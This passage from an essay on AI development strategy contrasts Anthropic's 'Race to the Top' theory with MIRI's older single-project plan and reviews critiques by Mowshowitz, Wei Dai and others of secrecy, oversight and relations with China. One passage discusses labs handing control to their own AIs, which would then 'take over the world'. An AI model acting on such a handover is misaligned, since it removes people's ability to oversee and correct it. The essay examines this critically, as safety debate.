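Anthropic argues instead that a careful company should build advanced AI and stay near the front. Under the "Race to the Top" theory that Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they copy its responsible practices to compete for staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

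Amodei denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", a fair summary of the single-project strategy. Anthropic doesn't have to finish first or stop anyone if others copy it. But he admits that the approach works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it leads others to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can set an example.

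Amodei's proposals for countries more clearly resemble the older plan. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning dangerous ones. Studying them for that purpose, he writes, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

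But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. ChinaTalk puts that lead at six to seven months. Each month of slowdown might shrink it by less than a month, since Chinese developers would have less to copy, but it is well short of the year or two Amodei would like. MIRI's plan had the same difficulty. Amodei proposes lengthening the lead with export controls and seeking an agreement with China. Qian doubts that any lead will feel long enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer.

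Critics are therefore wrong to call Anthropic's strategy a weaker single-project plan if they mean that the company intends to win alone and stop its rivals. But the strategy does, as they say, give a group of democracies the task MIRI gave to one project, which was to stay ahead and use the lead to work on safety.

Like the old plan, the strategy also depends on trusting the people in charge. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. Its 14-day wait before using new models in research exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches notes that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. Outside evaluators working at the company could check some of this. Anthropic has promised them the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz reports that they get less because the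 company has intellectual property to protect.

Critics have also asked what happens after a careful lab succeeds. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz asks how far the labs' plans amount to letting their own AIs take over the world "for the right reasons". He concludes that most companies know this would be deeply unpopular but have no better plan, and that every alternative is at least as bad except not building superintelligence. A lab that handed over control this way would be building what MIRI first aimed for, a sovereign, without the account of human values that MIRI thought a sovereign needed.

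### Better judgement about strategy

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai asks why so few people objected to MIRI's plan if it was bad on the arguments available in 2013. Either nobody had the job of thinking about how humanity should handle a technology like AI, he says, or the people who had it didn't try to talk MIRI out of its plan. He suggests imagining the same history on another planet and rating that species' chances.

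Dai had long worried that people are bad at philosophy compared with how quickly they invent things, and he now thinks that poor strategy may be an even greater danger. A civilisation that is good at strategy can recognise that it may be missing something in philosophy and stop in time, but one that is good only at philosophy may still make ruinous decisions. Better strategic advice from AI might help, but Dai thinks it could also do harm. He considers improving human judgement safer, though he knows no obvious way to do it. He still favours pausing or slowing AI to gain time, as he did twelve years earlier.

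He also advises people who campaign for a halt not to rest their whole case on the difficulty of alignment, because they will have no argument left if alignment starts to look easy. His objections about hidden flaws, concentrated power and consent would still apply. OpenAI's proposal to limit even a perfectly aligned AI shows that such arguments can now be heard inside a leading company.

Dai doesn't propose an institution for improving judgement, but the history suggests a modest first step. Organisations could publish their strategies while they can still change them, and pay outsiders to find the faults. MIRI published Yudkowsky's 2017 requirements only years later.

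### Where the advice conflicts

People following these recommendations would often obstruct one another, most clearly over secrecy. Companies can't agree on limits unless each can see how capable the others' models are. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanks OpenAI for publishing its figures and adds that this was more than Anthropic had done. Anthropic published its own figures two weeks after OpenAI did. But its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted, in a statement printed by ETV Bharat, that removing evidence from METR's report had made METR's work harder for others to check.

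One possible compromise is to publish how capable models are but keep the methods secret. This would suit an agreement on limits fairly well but wouldn't satisfy Dai, who wants outsiders to examine the designs. Some advocates of international agreements had hoped to avoid the choice between publication and secrecy. In one plan that backslashN describes, developers could safely publish their methods because inspectors would watch every group of chips large enough to use them. If a few thousand chips are enough to use the methods, publishing them becomes much more dangerous.

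The two sides' advice on China also conflicts. MIRI's treaty needs the United States and China to lead it together, while Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety but keep it as far behind as possible. Chinese officials have reason to think his real aim is to keep China behind. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, called Amodei's plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Export controls may lengthen the lead that a careful lab needs, but they may also make the treaty harder to get.

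Individual researchers face a similar choice when a leading lab offers them a job. Someone planning for hurried developers has reason to accept, because a few careful employees may be the only protection. Amodei's theory also supports accepting, since the lab's influence depends partly on attracting such people. Someone working for a halt has reason to refuse, because good safety staff make it easier for the lab to sell its products, recruit others and keep building. The researcher could ask the lab to state in writing what would make it stop, and to let them tell an outside evaluator if it met those conditions and carried on.
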